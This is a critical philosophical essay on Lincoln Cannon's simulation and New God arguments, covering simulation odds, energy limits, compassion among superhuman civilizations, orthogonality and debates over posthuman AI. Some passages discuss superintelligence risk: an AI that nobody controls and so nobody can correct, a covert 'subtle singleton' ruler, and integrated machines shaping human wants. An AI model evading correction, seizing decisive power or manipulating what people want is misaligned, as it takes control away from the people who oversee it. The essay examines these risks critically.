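
### Somebody has to be first

Cannon added *o* to the formula because of an objection Brian Eggleston made in a critique on a Stanford course website. Eggleston pointed out that we can't count the people we will simulate ourselves, because we know we aren't them. Our own future can't be our creator, so the argument needs another world capable of producing simulators, whereas Bostrom could rely on the existence of ours. Whether we should believe there is another depends on how likely we thought it was to begin with. Someone who thinks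 it very unlikely can reject all three of Bostrom's statements.

Bostrom answers a similar objection, that we might be an early generation whose simulations don't exist yet. People inside an ancestor simulation can't tell which generation they belong to either. If everybody concludes that they came first, almost everybody is wrong. Eggleston is sure that he isn't one of the people our descendants will simulate, but a simulated Eggleston would be sure of this for the same reasons.

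This answer works only when created people can't tell that they came later. Bostrom notes that people on a terraformed planet could work out the age of the universe, just as we can. If our descendants terraform a planet a billion years from now, its inhabitants will see an older universe than we do, so we know we aren't among them. Cannon extended the argument to planets, where Bostrom's answer doesn't work, so he needed one of his own.

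In *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation*, Cannon argues that if a technology is feasible and beneficial and one civilization achieves it, others in similar conditions probably have achieved it or will. He calls this principle technological uniformity. He bases it partly on the principle of mediocrity, under which we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence otherwise. He also points to convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. Insects, birds and bats each evolved flight. People invented farming on several continents, and writing in Sumer, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica. Cannon concludes that "we could not have become simulators unless other simulators already exist", and his calculator fixes *o* at 1.

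That conclusion is stronger than the principle supports. If others "have achieved it or will", they may all do so after us, and some civilization has to be first. The examples also come from a single planet, where many kinds of animals had reason to see and many human societies had reason to keep records. They show that similar conditions often produce similar solutions, but not how often those conditions occur. Only one species on this planet has built computers. Shared physics shows that predecessors were possible, and mediocrity gives some reason to expect them, but neither makes them certain. The calculator sets the value to 1, even though its explanation describes predecessors only as "highly likely".

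Cannon might reply that he doesn't need *o* to be close to 1. If each creator in the example makes a million worlds instead of a thousand, an *o* of 0.001 again gives 0.91. The formula works if *o* is a known share of worlds that came before ours. But the calculator also describes *o* as the chance that anybody came before us, and the formula then gives the wrong answer. If there is one chance in a thousand that we had predecessors, the chance that a predecessor created us can't be higher than that, however many worlds it would have made.

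### How much energy it would take

The best-known scientific attack comes from Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the principle that computation costs energy. He uses a limit from black hole physics on how much information a region of space can contain, and then calculates the energy needed to encode that much. He considers three simulations:

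| Simulation | Information | Energy needed to encode it |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | About 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy the visible universe contains |
| Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | About what a whole cluster of stars would release if it turned entirely into energy |
| Earth in low detail | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | What the Sun gives off in about two minutes |

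The low-detail Earth still has to agree with experiments. Very energetic neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet, reach the IceCube detector at the South Pole, and Vazza argues that a simulation must be fine enough to track them. An advanced civilization could store this version, but running it is much harder. The fastest computer that physics seems to allow is a black hole, and by Vazza's figures it would need between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 1.3 million to 100 million years, to simulate one second on Earth. (His paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, apparently a conversion error.) To run in real time, the computer would need more power than all the stars in the visible universe could supply. He concludes that no universe like ours could simulate ours, though one with very different physical constants might.

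People inside the simulation wouldn't notice how slowly it ran. But such a slow and expensive computer would produce few worlds, and the argument depends on there being a great many.

In 2003, Bostrom had already called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible." In his argument, the simulators need only reproduce what people notice. They can leave out most of the inside of the Earth, fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope, and edit the memories of anyone who spots a mistake. On this view, they can produce the right reading at the IceCube detector without tracking a neutrino through the planet.

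Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, makes the same point, which is his best. Nobody knows how little physical detail a conscious experience requires, and Vazza's calculation doesn't establish it. Cannon also argues that Vazza underestimates superintelligence, which might enclose stars to capture their light, draw energy from spinning black holes or find sources nobody has imagined. This argument is weaker, because Vazza's limits come from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, not present engineering. Enclosing stars wouldn't help a simulator who needs more energy than all stars produce. Cannon's last argument is that our world is a "proof of concept", since something evidently has the energy to run it. But the fact that a world exists doesn't show that anybody could build one, any more than the Sun shows that anybody could build a star.

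In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary in the same journal, Edge and Brown (2026) also objected to Vazza's paper. They note that Vazza gives one paragraph to a simulation of experience alone, where he says that simulating people who share a world and do experiments in it would soon require nearly as much computation as simulating a planet. They say he asserts this without showing it. Vazza (2026) joked on Mastodon that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and stood by his view. Edge and Brown are right about the gap in his argument, though they haven't shown that a simulation of experience would take little computation.

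Cannon accepts that alternative physics can't save the hypothesis from Vazza's limits, because uniformity supports conclusions only about civilizations in conditions like ours, which are the ones those limits cover. Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, similarly objects that Bostrom trusts our evidence about the limits of computers while doubting our evidence about what we ourselves are made of. Bostrom answers such objections by saying that if we aren't in a simulation, our evidence about computers is sound, and if we are, his third statement is true anyway. This preserves his claim that at least one of his three statements is true, but it gives nobody a way to estimate how many worlds a creator outside our physics could make.

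Terraforming avoids Vazza's limits because a real planet needs no computer to run it. A simulated world that fills in details only on demand would be a problem for quantum archaeology, another of Cannon's hopes. Quantum archaeologists couldn't trace the smoke of a burned diary if nobody had looked at the smoke closely enough for the computer to produce it.

### What if conscious simulations are impossible?

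Even if Vazza is wrong, nobody has shown that a computer can contain a world of conscious people. Putting an average into Cannon's formula can easily hide this uncertainty. In the earlier invented example, where *o* is 1, we might think it equally likely that each creator makes a thousand worlds and that creating worlds is impossible. The average is then 500 worlds, for which the formula gives 0.83. But the fraction created is really either 0.91 or zero, with equal chances, so our credence should be about 0.45. It would stay below one half even if the first possibility were a trillion worlds per creator.

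So a large *w* can't make up for doubt about whether creation is possible. Cannon could reply that his version includes terraforming, which seems much easier than creating minds in a computer. That is an advantage, but terraforming faces the problem of dates, and Bostrom adds that we would have to assume that creatures like us evolve on such planets and can't detect the engineering.

### Is it insane to believe this?

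Blake Ostler, a Mormon philosopher, has called Cannon insane for believing that we live in a simulation. In *Still Insane for Believing the Simulation Hypothesis*, Cannon (2019) responds to a podcast in which Ostler said that people who believe this "have serious problems in assessing reality". Ostler compared the idea with being a brain in a vat or a prisoner in *The Matrix*, and thought it meaningless because no experience could prove or disprove it. He also argued that people can tell dreams from waking life by using everything else they know.

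Cannon admits that he finds reality hard to assess. He objects that Ostler assumes a computed world must be inferior. He says that he was modeled on his parents, and nobody thinks he is less real than they are. He adds that people can test some specific versions of the hypothesis, and that physicists have already ruled some out. He also finds it odd that Ostler calls him crazy for a belief that Ostler says nobody can disprove.

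That last reply is a weak defense, since many delusions can't be disproved. But Ostler is wrong that no evidence could bear on the question. If we came close to making many worlds ourselves without a disaster, Bostrom's first two statements would look less likely and the third more likely. Cannon's argument may fail, but it isn't insane to follow an argument about probabilities.

Cannon's belief goes further than the argument. In *The Universe IS the Neohuman*, Cannon (2008) wrote that he couldn't say with certainty whether we live in a computed world or whether we will ever create many. In his reply to Ostler, he says, "I believe that our world is a computation." He also reports that he might have left his church without the hypothesis, which helped him regain his faith in God. His experience answers Ostler's charge that the idea makes no practical difference, but it isn't evidence that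 the idea is true.

### New worlds instead of old ones

Another, friendlier Mormon objection comes from Rational Faiths' *Simulation Argument*, by a chemistry teacher named Jonathan. He thinks advanced beings would want to renew ties with their dead ancestors but would soon lose interest in replaying the past, and would rather create new futures and raise new children. He also thinks God would want to be surprised by his children. He doubts that people in a computer could ever surpass whoever built it, but thinks people in a newly created universe might.

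Jonathan therefore accepts that the universe was created but not that it is simulated. He borrows the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that each black hole begins a new universe, so universes with many black holes produce the most new universes. If intelligent beings learned to make black holes that start universes with people in them, created universes might eventually outnumber natural ones. Jonathan admits that this is speculative and that such a creator might have no way to reach the people inside. That would be a problem for Mormons, who expect God to answer prayers and raise the dead.

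Cannon's general version allows for this kind of creation, so Jonathan's objection mainly weakens the family history version. The objection may still reduce *w*, because Cannon counts only worlds with people like us, and creators who want something new may prefer to make people unlike us. On the other hand, Cannon's community would supply the motive Jonathan finds lacking, since people who believe they have a duty to resurrect every ancestor may not lose interest in the past once they understand it.

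### Why hope that our world is computed?

In 2016 Elon Musk told a technology conference that there was a "one in billions" chance that we aren't living in a simulation. According to the news report *Elon Musk*, he also said he hoped he was right, because otherwise the world would end. Cannon discussed the remark that year in *You Should Hope You're Living in a Computed World*, an essay he lists in *Simulation Argument*, his index to the subject.

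Musk is far too confident in his odds, because he takes for granted that people can make such simulations and do. The hope that we live in a simulation makes more sense. By the either/or argument, if nobody created our world, we will almost certainly never create many worlds, perhaps because we will die out first. Bostrom likewise wrote in 2003 that we may hope we live in a simulation, because that would make early extinction less likely. If we discovered that an earlier civilization had created us, we would know that at least one had survived long enough to do it.

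That would be encouraging, but we couldn't infer much from it about our own chances. In the example above, the chance that somebody created our world is 91 percent, but the chance that we become superhuman is only 10 percent. Bostrom also warns that if simulating an advanced civilization takes too many resources, the simulators may switch off our simulation just before we become one. In that case, he says, we should hope that advanced civilizations exist and don't run simulations.

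A computed world could also give Ann a better chance of resurrection than any historian can. Whoever ran it might have saved a complete copy of her before she died in the eighteenth century. If they cared enough, they could then restore her without tracing anything from her grave.

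## Why Cannon expects superintelligent successors to be compassionate

Whoever holds Ann's saved copy will restore her only if they care about her. Cannon thinks they probably would care, because he expects superhuman civilizations to be more compassionate than we are. He reasons that when many people hold great power, they have to cooperate more and more closely or destroy one another. He calls this the Compassion Argument. Together with the Creation Argument, it forms the New God Argument, his case for faith in God.

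### Raising machines like children

In *Messianic Postures toward Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2008) wrote that whether AI will surpass the brightest human minds depends on whether one counts enhanced human minds, since information technology is becoming more intimate as it becomes more powerful. He still describes AI as an extension of human intelligence and spirit, and he doesn't picture the future as a contest between people and machines. He thinks of God as a community of advanced minds and says the only God worthy of worship is one in which no single member holds all the power.

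In *Our Spiritual and Technological Evolution*, Cannon (2023) warns that AI could surpass us and enslave or destroy us, but that we would also lose a great deal by suppressing it. He proposes that we raise it as we would a child. Mormons regard human beings as God's spirit children, and in *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2025) describes AI as ours. He thinks moral agency comes in degrees, so AI might gradually acquire it with our help. He expects AI to embody our cruelty if we treat it as a slave.

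Cannon wrote that essay about a speech by Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the LDS Church. Gong had urged people not to let technology, or the small group developing it, dictate AI's moral compass. Cannon concludes that no concentrated power should control AI, and that it should eventually become "God with us". This goes well beyond anything he quotes from Gong, who called AI a tool and said it can't create God. Cannon's position is also risky, because if nobody controls an AI, nobody can correct it. Parents accept the same risk with children, but no child grows up able to overpower everyone else.

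### The argument in its 2026 form

Cannon first presented the New God Argument with Joseph West and Chris Bradford at a symposium in Salt Lake City in August 2008, according to Cannon's index *New God Argument*. In *New God Argument Version 4.0*, Cannon (2026) sets out the latest version, which in plain words runs like this:

1. We will probably survive long enough to become a superhuman civilization.
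2. Either we will probably die out first, or we will probably concentrate power in a singleton, or superhuman civilizations are probably more compassionate than we are. (A singleton is a single agent or authority with decisive power over a civilization.)
3. We will probably decentralize power.
4. So superhuman civilizations are probably more compassionate than we are.
5. By the Creation Argument, if we will probably also create many worlds that repeat our evolutionary history, a superhuman civilization probably created ours.
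6. So superhuman civilizations are probably more compassionate than we are, and one of them probably created our world.

Cannon says such a creator may qualify as God. He argues that anyone who trusts in our superhuman potential should also trust in a God of this kind, and that atheism may therefore amount to distrust in our own future. He doesn't claim to have proved that God exists.

The case for compassion has changed more than any other part of the argument. In 2008 it consisted of three "Charity Arguments". One was that an advanced civilization within reach of us could probably have stopped our progress, so our progress so far indicates at least minimal benevolence. Another was that if weapons improve faster than defenses, only benevolent civilizations survive. The third was that creators would treat their creations at least as well as they think their own creators should treat them.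 Cannon later kept only the argument about weapons, then specified that the destructive power must be widely held, and by 2019 had replaced destructive power with power in general. He regards the older versions as special cases of the present one.

In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (2025), Marek Wójtowicz of the University of Silesia in Poland checked the logic of a version of the argument that Cannon published in 2022. He found it valid provided that "probably" means a chance above 50 percent, which Cannon can easily accept. But two claims can each be probable even when it isn't probable that both are true. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a superhuman civilization created our world, and a 60 percent chance that any such civilization is compassionate. If the two are independent, the chance that a compassionate civilization created our world is only 36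 percent. Cannon doesn't make a logical mistake, because his conclusion states the two claims separately, but a believer needs both to be true of the same civilization.

Wójtowicz also made two objections that don't work. He said that superhumanity can't both come from humanity and create it, but Cannon means two different civilizations, one that created humanity and another that comes from it. He also called the argument circular because Cannon assumes that superhumanity will exist. But Cannon assumes only that we will become superhuman, and he is trying to establish whether anyone did so before us.

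### Compassion or caution?

Cannon gives his fullest defense of the Compassion Argument in answer to a friend's questions. In *New God Argument Version 3.4*, Cannon (2019) starts from the idea that every intelligence needs resources, whatever it ultimately wants. Intelligences therefore meet wherever there are resources, and each must choose whether to conquer or cooperate. Game theory suggests that they are more likely to cooperate if they have about equal power. As they become more powerful, they become more dangerous to one another and need to cooperate more. Cannon says that cooperation at its limit is "practically indistinguishable from compassion".

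His friend objected that compassion is a feeling and often leads to no action, and suggested that he talk about love instead. Cannon replied that he is arguing only that superhuman beings would behave as we expect truly compassionate people to behave, not that they would feel compassion.

This makes his conclusion easier to reach, and so does his definition of compassion as the "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals". By this definition, two nuclear powers that leave each other alone for fear of retaliation are showing compassion. And if compassion is a capacity, a civilization gains more of it just by becoming richer and more powerful, even if it never helps anyone, which is less than most people who pray for help want. Cannon also concedes that at any given level of power, people need only enough cooperation to survive.

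Wójtowicz found the step from shared power to compassion "hardly convincing", and asked toward whom superhumanity would be compassionate. That question is much harder for Cannon to answer. The European powers cooperated with one another when they divided up Africa in the 1880s, but their cooperation didn't benefit Africans. Cannon says that when one intelligence is much more powerful than another, it is hard or impossible to predict whether it will cooperate or conquer. Creators and the people in their worlds are about as unequal as two parties can be. In *Ep 51*, a Christian Transhumanist Association podcast, Cannon argues that you can't be genuine friends with someone who is incapable of being your enemy, which would mean that nobody in our world can be friends with its creator yet.

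The old Charity Arguments would help Cannon here. If creators suspect that somebody created them too, they have a reason to treat their creations as they would like their own creators to treat them. This applies however weak the creations are, but it persuades only creators who think their own creators might be watching, or who already care about fairness. In 2019 Cannon also argued that making new creators spreads power and so reduces the risk of conquest, which would give a civilization a motive to help us become its equals. I don't think either reason is a special case of the argument from shared power, and Cannon would do better to restore them as separate arguments.

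### From our civilization to all of them

Cannon's assumptions about survival and shared power are about humanity, but his conclusion covers every superhuman civilization. Even if humans share power, other civilizations may not have. Cannon could appeal to technological uniformity, his principle that civilizations in similar conditions tend to develop similar technology. But human societies with the same technology have been both democracies and dictatorships, so the principle is much less useful for predicting how a civilization governs itself than for predicting its technology.

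Our creator could be a singleton without our knowing. In *Is God a Subtle Singleton?*, Cannon (2009) quoted Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent machine might rule a world almost undetectably, acting only to enforce background conditions such as security.

Cannon answers much of this by saying that he is talking about trust, which he defines as belief that something is reliable or effective for achieving goals. He thinks we may have practical and moral reasons to trust that we will survive and share power. But as with the Creation Argument, such trust can only help shape the future. A student who trusts that she will pass an exam may study harder and so pass, but her confidence is not evidence that last year's students passed.

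People can also work for an outcome they think unlikely, as a doctor does when treating a patient with a one in ten chance of survival. An atheist can devote her life to a superhuman future without believing it will probably arrive, and the argument then doesn't oblige her to believe in God. Cannon has a better case against transhumanists who conclude from the evidence that we will probably become superhuman, because he can fairly ask them why nobody else would have done so first.

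### Why would compassionate creators repeat this history?

Cannon expects superhuman civilizations to be compassionate and to create many worlds that repeat their evolutionary history. In that history, animals have been eating one another for more than half a billion years, and until about two centuries ago nearly half of all children died before growing up. It is hard to see why compassionate beings would want to repeat such suffering many times.

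In his 2019 answers, Cannon says the only ethical explanations for deliberately creating a world with so much suffering depend on "genuine creativity consequent to genuine risk". He says he "would become an atheist again" if he became convinced that there was a best possible state for everything, presumably because a compassionate creator could then have given us that state directly. He doesn't believe such a state exists, so he thinks new creators can develop only in an open world, where things can go badly wrong.

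This explains why a good creator might permit some suffering, but not why there should be this much. A parent can let a child climb trees without giving her smallpox. The explanation is especially weak if the creator is repeating a known history, because a creator whose ancestors suffered from smallpox would know what it does. Cannon could say that people in the new world will make different choices, but a child who dies at two makes hardly any. Resurrection might make up for her suffering, but a doctor who can heal a wound still shouldn't inflict it without a good reason.

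Cannon thinks superhuman beings would create such worlds for the same reasons we study cosmology, archaeology and family history, and because understanding their own past would give them power over rivals. These motives are believable, but they don't justify making billions of people suffer.

Compassionate civilizations might therefore create few worlds like ours, or create only gentler ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten superhuman civilizations are compassionate, and that each of these creates one world like ours while each of the others creates a hundred. Compassionate civilizations would then have created only nine of every 109 such worlds. Our own creator would probably not be compassionate, even if Cannon is right that superhuman civilizations probably are.

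### Can a superintelligence want anything at all?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only goal could be to make paperclips. If the thesis is true, we can't count on intelligence alone to make our successors kind.

Cannon thinks intelligence and goals are only partly independent. In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, Cannon (2012) noted that Bostrom himself allows exceptions to their independence. A simple mind can't hold a complex goal, and a mind that wants to be stupid and can modify itself won't stay intelligent for long. Cannon extended the second exception to any goal that undermines the mind pursuing it, such as destroying the environment that mind depends on. In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) added that a mind's structure may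 rule out even simple goals. For example, humans are more complex than butterflies but may be unable to want some of the things butterflies want.

These qualifications are sensible, but they don't make superintelligence much safer. The reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* describes the thesis as a claim about which minds are possible, including AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. Cannon's exceptions rule out neither. He warns that people who carelessly assume a superintelligence will share their goals could contribute to "suffering and destruction". In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, Cannon (2014) also accepted that goals may vary far more than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

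In *Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, his index to the subject, Cannon makes the larger claim that a superintelligence probably can't persist without cooperation and decentralization. That doesn't follow from the impossibility of self-defeating goals, because an AI that wanted only to stay in power and had beaten every rival would not be defeating itself. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) also argues that intelligence and goals are connected, but that selection pulls minds toward self-preservation, resources and strategy. A mind with those goals might cooperate with equals it couldn't defeat, but it would have no reason to spare anyone weaker. So Cannon's claim still depends on a world with many powers of about the same strength.

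### One good ruler

Some people would rather have a single superintelligent ruler, as long as it was benevolent. In *As One of Us* (2026), Cannon considers the proposal that tyranny may result from shortsightedness. On this view, human rulers serve a faction because they can't keep more people than that in mind, whereas a superintelligence could understand and even empathize with practically everyone.

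Cannon's other work contains a good reply. A ruler who understands what everyone wants may not want them to have it, and a skilled torturer also needs to understand his victims. If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, everything depends on the ruler already having them, and nobody would be strong enough to correct it. *The Second War in Heaven* (Cannon, 2024) makes the same case through a Mormon story about a council of gods and spirits before the world began. In his reading, the gods sped up some spirits' development by giving them bodies, and held back others who sought centralized power. He thinks we should do the same with AI and raise one another.

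But sharing power is dangerous too. If a million people could each destroy civilization, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, civilization would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving that year. Compassion on average wouldn't be enough, because one person could destroy civilization. Cannon's hopes that we will survive and that we will share power therefore conflict, and this is the main reason to want a singleton that guarantees security. Cannon wants people to build ways of coordinating and to share power through them. He would have to show that these could stop any one person from destroying civilization without becoming a singleton themselves.

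Cannon's objection to a single ruler also applies to his own God. A community of gods may share power among themselves, but together they would still have decisive power over us. Cannon thinks that if one of them tried to stop new creators from arising, others would probably unite against it. This might protect us, provided enough of them wanted more creators.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Cannon thinks secular philosophy is moving toward his view. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that advanced beings elsewhere, whom he calls the cosmic host, may have preferences or agreements that amount to norms for the cosmos. These beings might be distant civilizations, simulators or gods. He argues that we have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. He also suggests that the host may care more about whether we build a well-behaved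 superintelligence than about how soon we build it.

In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) replies that what Bostrom calls the cosmic host is God. He reads the host's norms as the kind of cooperation that the Compassion Argument predicts, and compares Bostrom's patience about timing to the Book of Mormon's advice not to run faster than one has strength. He also argues that accelerating technology is making atheism harder to sustain, because people can already do things their ancestors would have considered godlike. He calls it incoherent to trust in a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Unlike Bostrom, he rules out supernatural members of the host, because he thinks God must be natural.

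Cannon and Bostrom agree that superhuman intelligence probably already exists. But Bostrom's host could agree on norms that mainly suit its own members, as the European powers did in Africa. He says we have prudential as well as moral reasons to comply, but people also obey mafias out of prudence, so the prudential reasons don't show that the host is compassionate. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the whole idea rests on assumptions about the motives of aliens and superintelligences that need better support. Cannon's identification of the host with a compassionate God needs even more support.

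### Should we create a posthuman species?

In *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion*, Cannon (2026) writes about AI with more urgency than before, warning that our chance to shape superhuman intelligence is passing. He argues that the central risk is that machines' interests diverge from ours, not that machines become too intelligent. His remedy is "intimate integration" of human and machine intelligence, guided by the shared purpose that religious communities know how to cultivate. He thinks people can become like God only together, and that enhancing individuals without such a community is only "a more sophisticated form of selfishness".

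Integration could bring machine interests into line with human ones, but it could also change people to suit the machines, because a machine that is part of how someone thinks is well placed to influence what that person wants. The person's interests and the machine's would then match perfectly.

The same year, Ted Peters organized a debate among theologians and other scholars on whether global society should support AI that enhances humanity and even generates a posthuman species. Pope Leo XIV had recently warned in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, against promises of "a purely technical form of salvation". In *My Affirmation of Superhumanity*, Cannon argues for supporting such AI. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love*, Peters argues that selfless love, not intelligence, shows people how to live, and that hopes for a posthuman superintelligence are unrealistic and resemble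 faith in a false messiah.

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Judaism at Arizona State University, argues the negative side in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (Peters, 2026). She calls transhumanism a program for the "planned obsolescence" of humanity, in which enhanced people give way to human-machine hybrids. She credits AI with benefits in medicine but blames it for lost jobs, loneliness, weaker education, environmental damage and a new class of technology oligarchs. She wants governments to regulate AI and tax its makers to compensate the people it has harmed.

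Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher and theologian who wrote the rebuttal, objects that she conflates several things. Using AI to diagnose cancer, for example, doesn't commit anyone to a posthuman species. He adds that inequality and exploitation are much older than AI, and that people should ask who owns the technology and who bears its risks. But he shares her worry about false messiahs and says his comments don't really amount to a rebuttal.

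Tirosh-Samuelson's complaint about oligarchs is a bigger problem for Cannon than her complaint about obsolescence, because he agrees with her that concentrated power is dangerous. If AI is already concentrating power, that is evidence against his assumption that we will probably decentralize it. He can answer that this is why people should work to spread power, but that doesn't show that they probably will.

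On obsolescence, Cannon replies that people would become superhuman themselves, so nobody would have to be replaced. *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin*, another installment of the debate, likewise argues that posthuman beings could exist without making humans obsolete. People who prefer to stay as they are would be far weaker than their superhuman neighbors, and Cannon admits that nobody can reliably predict how the strong will treat the weak.
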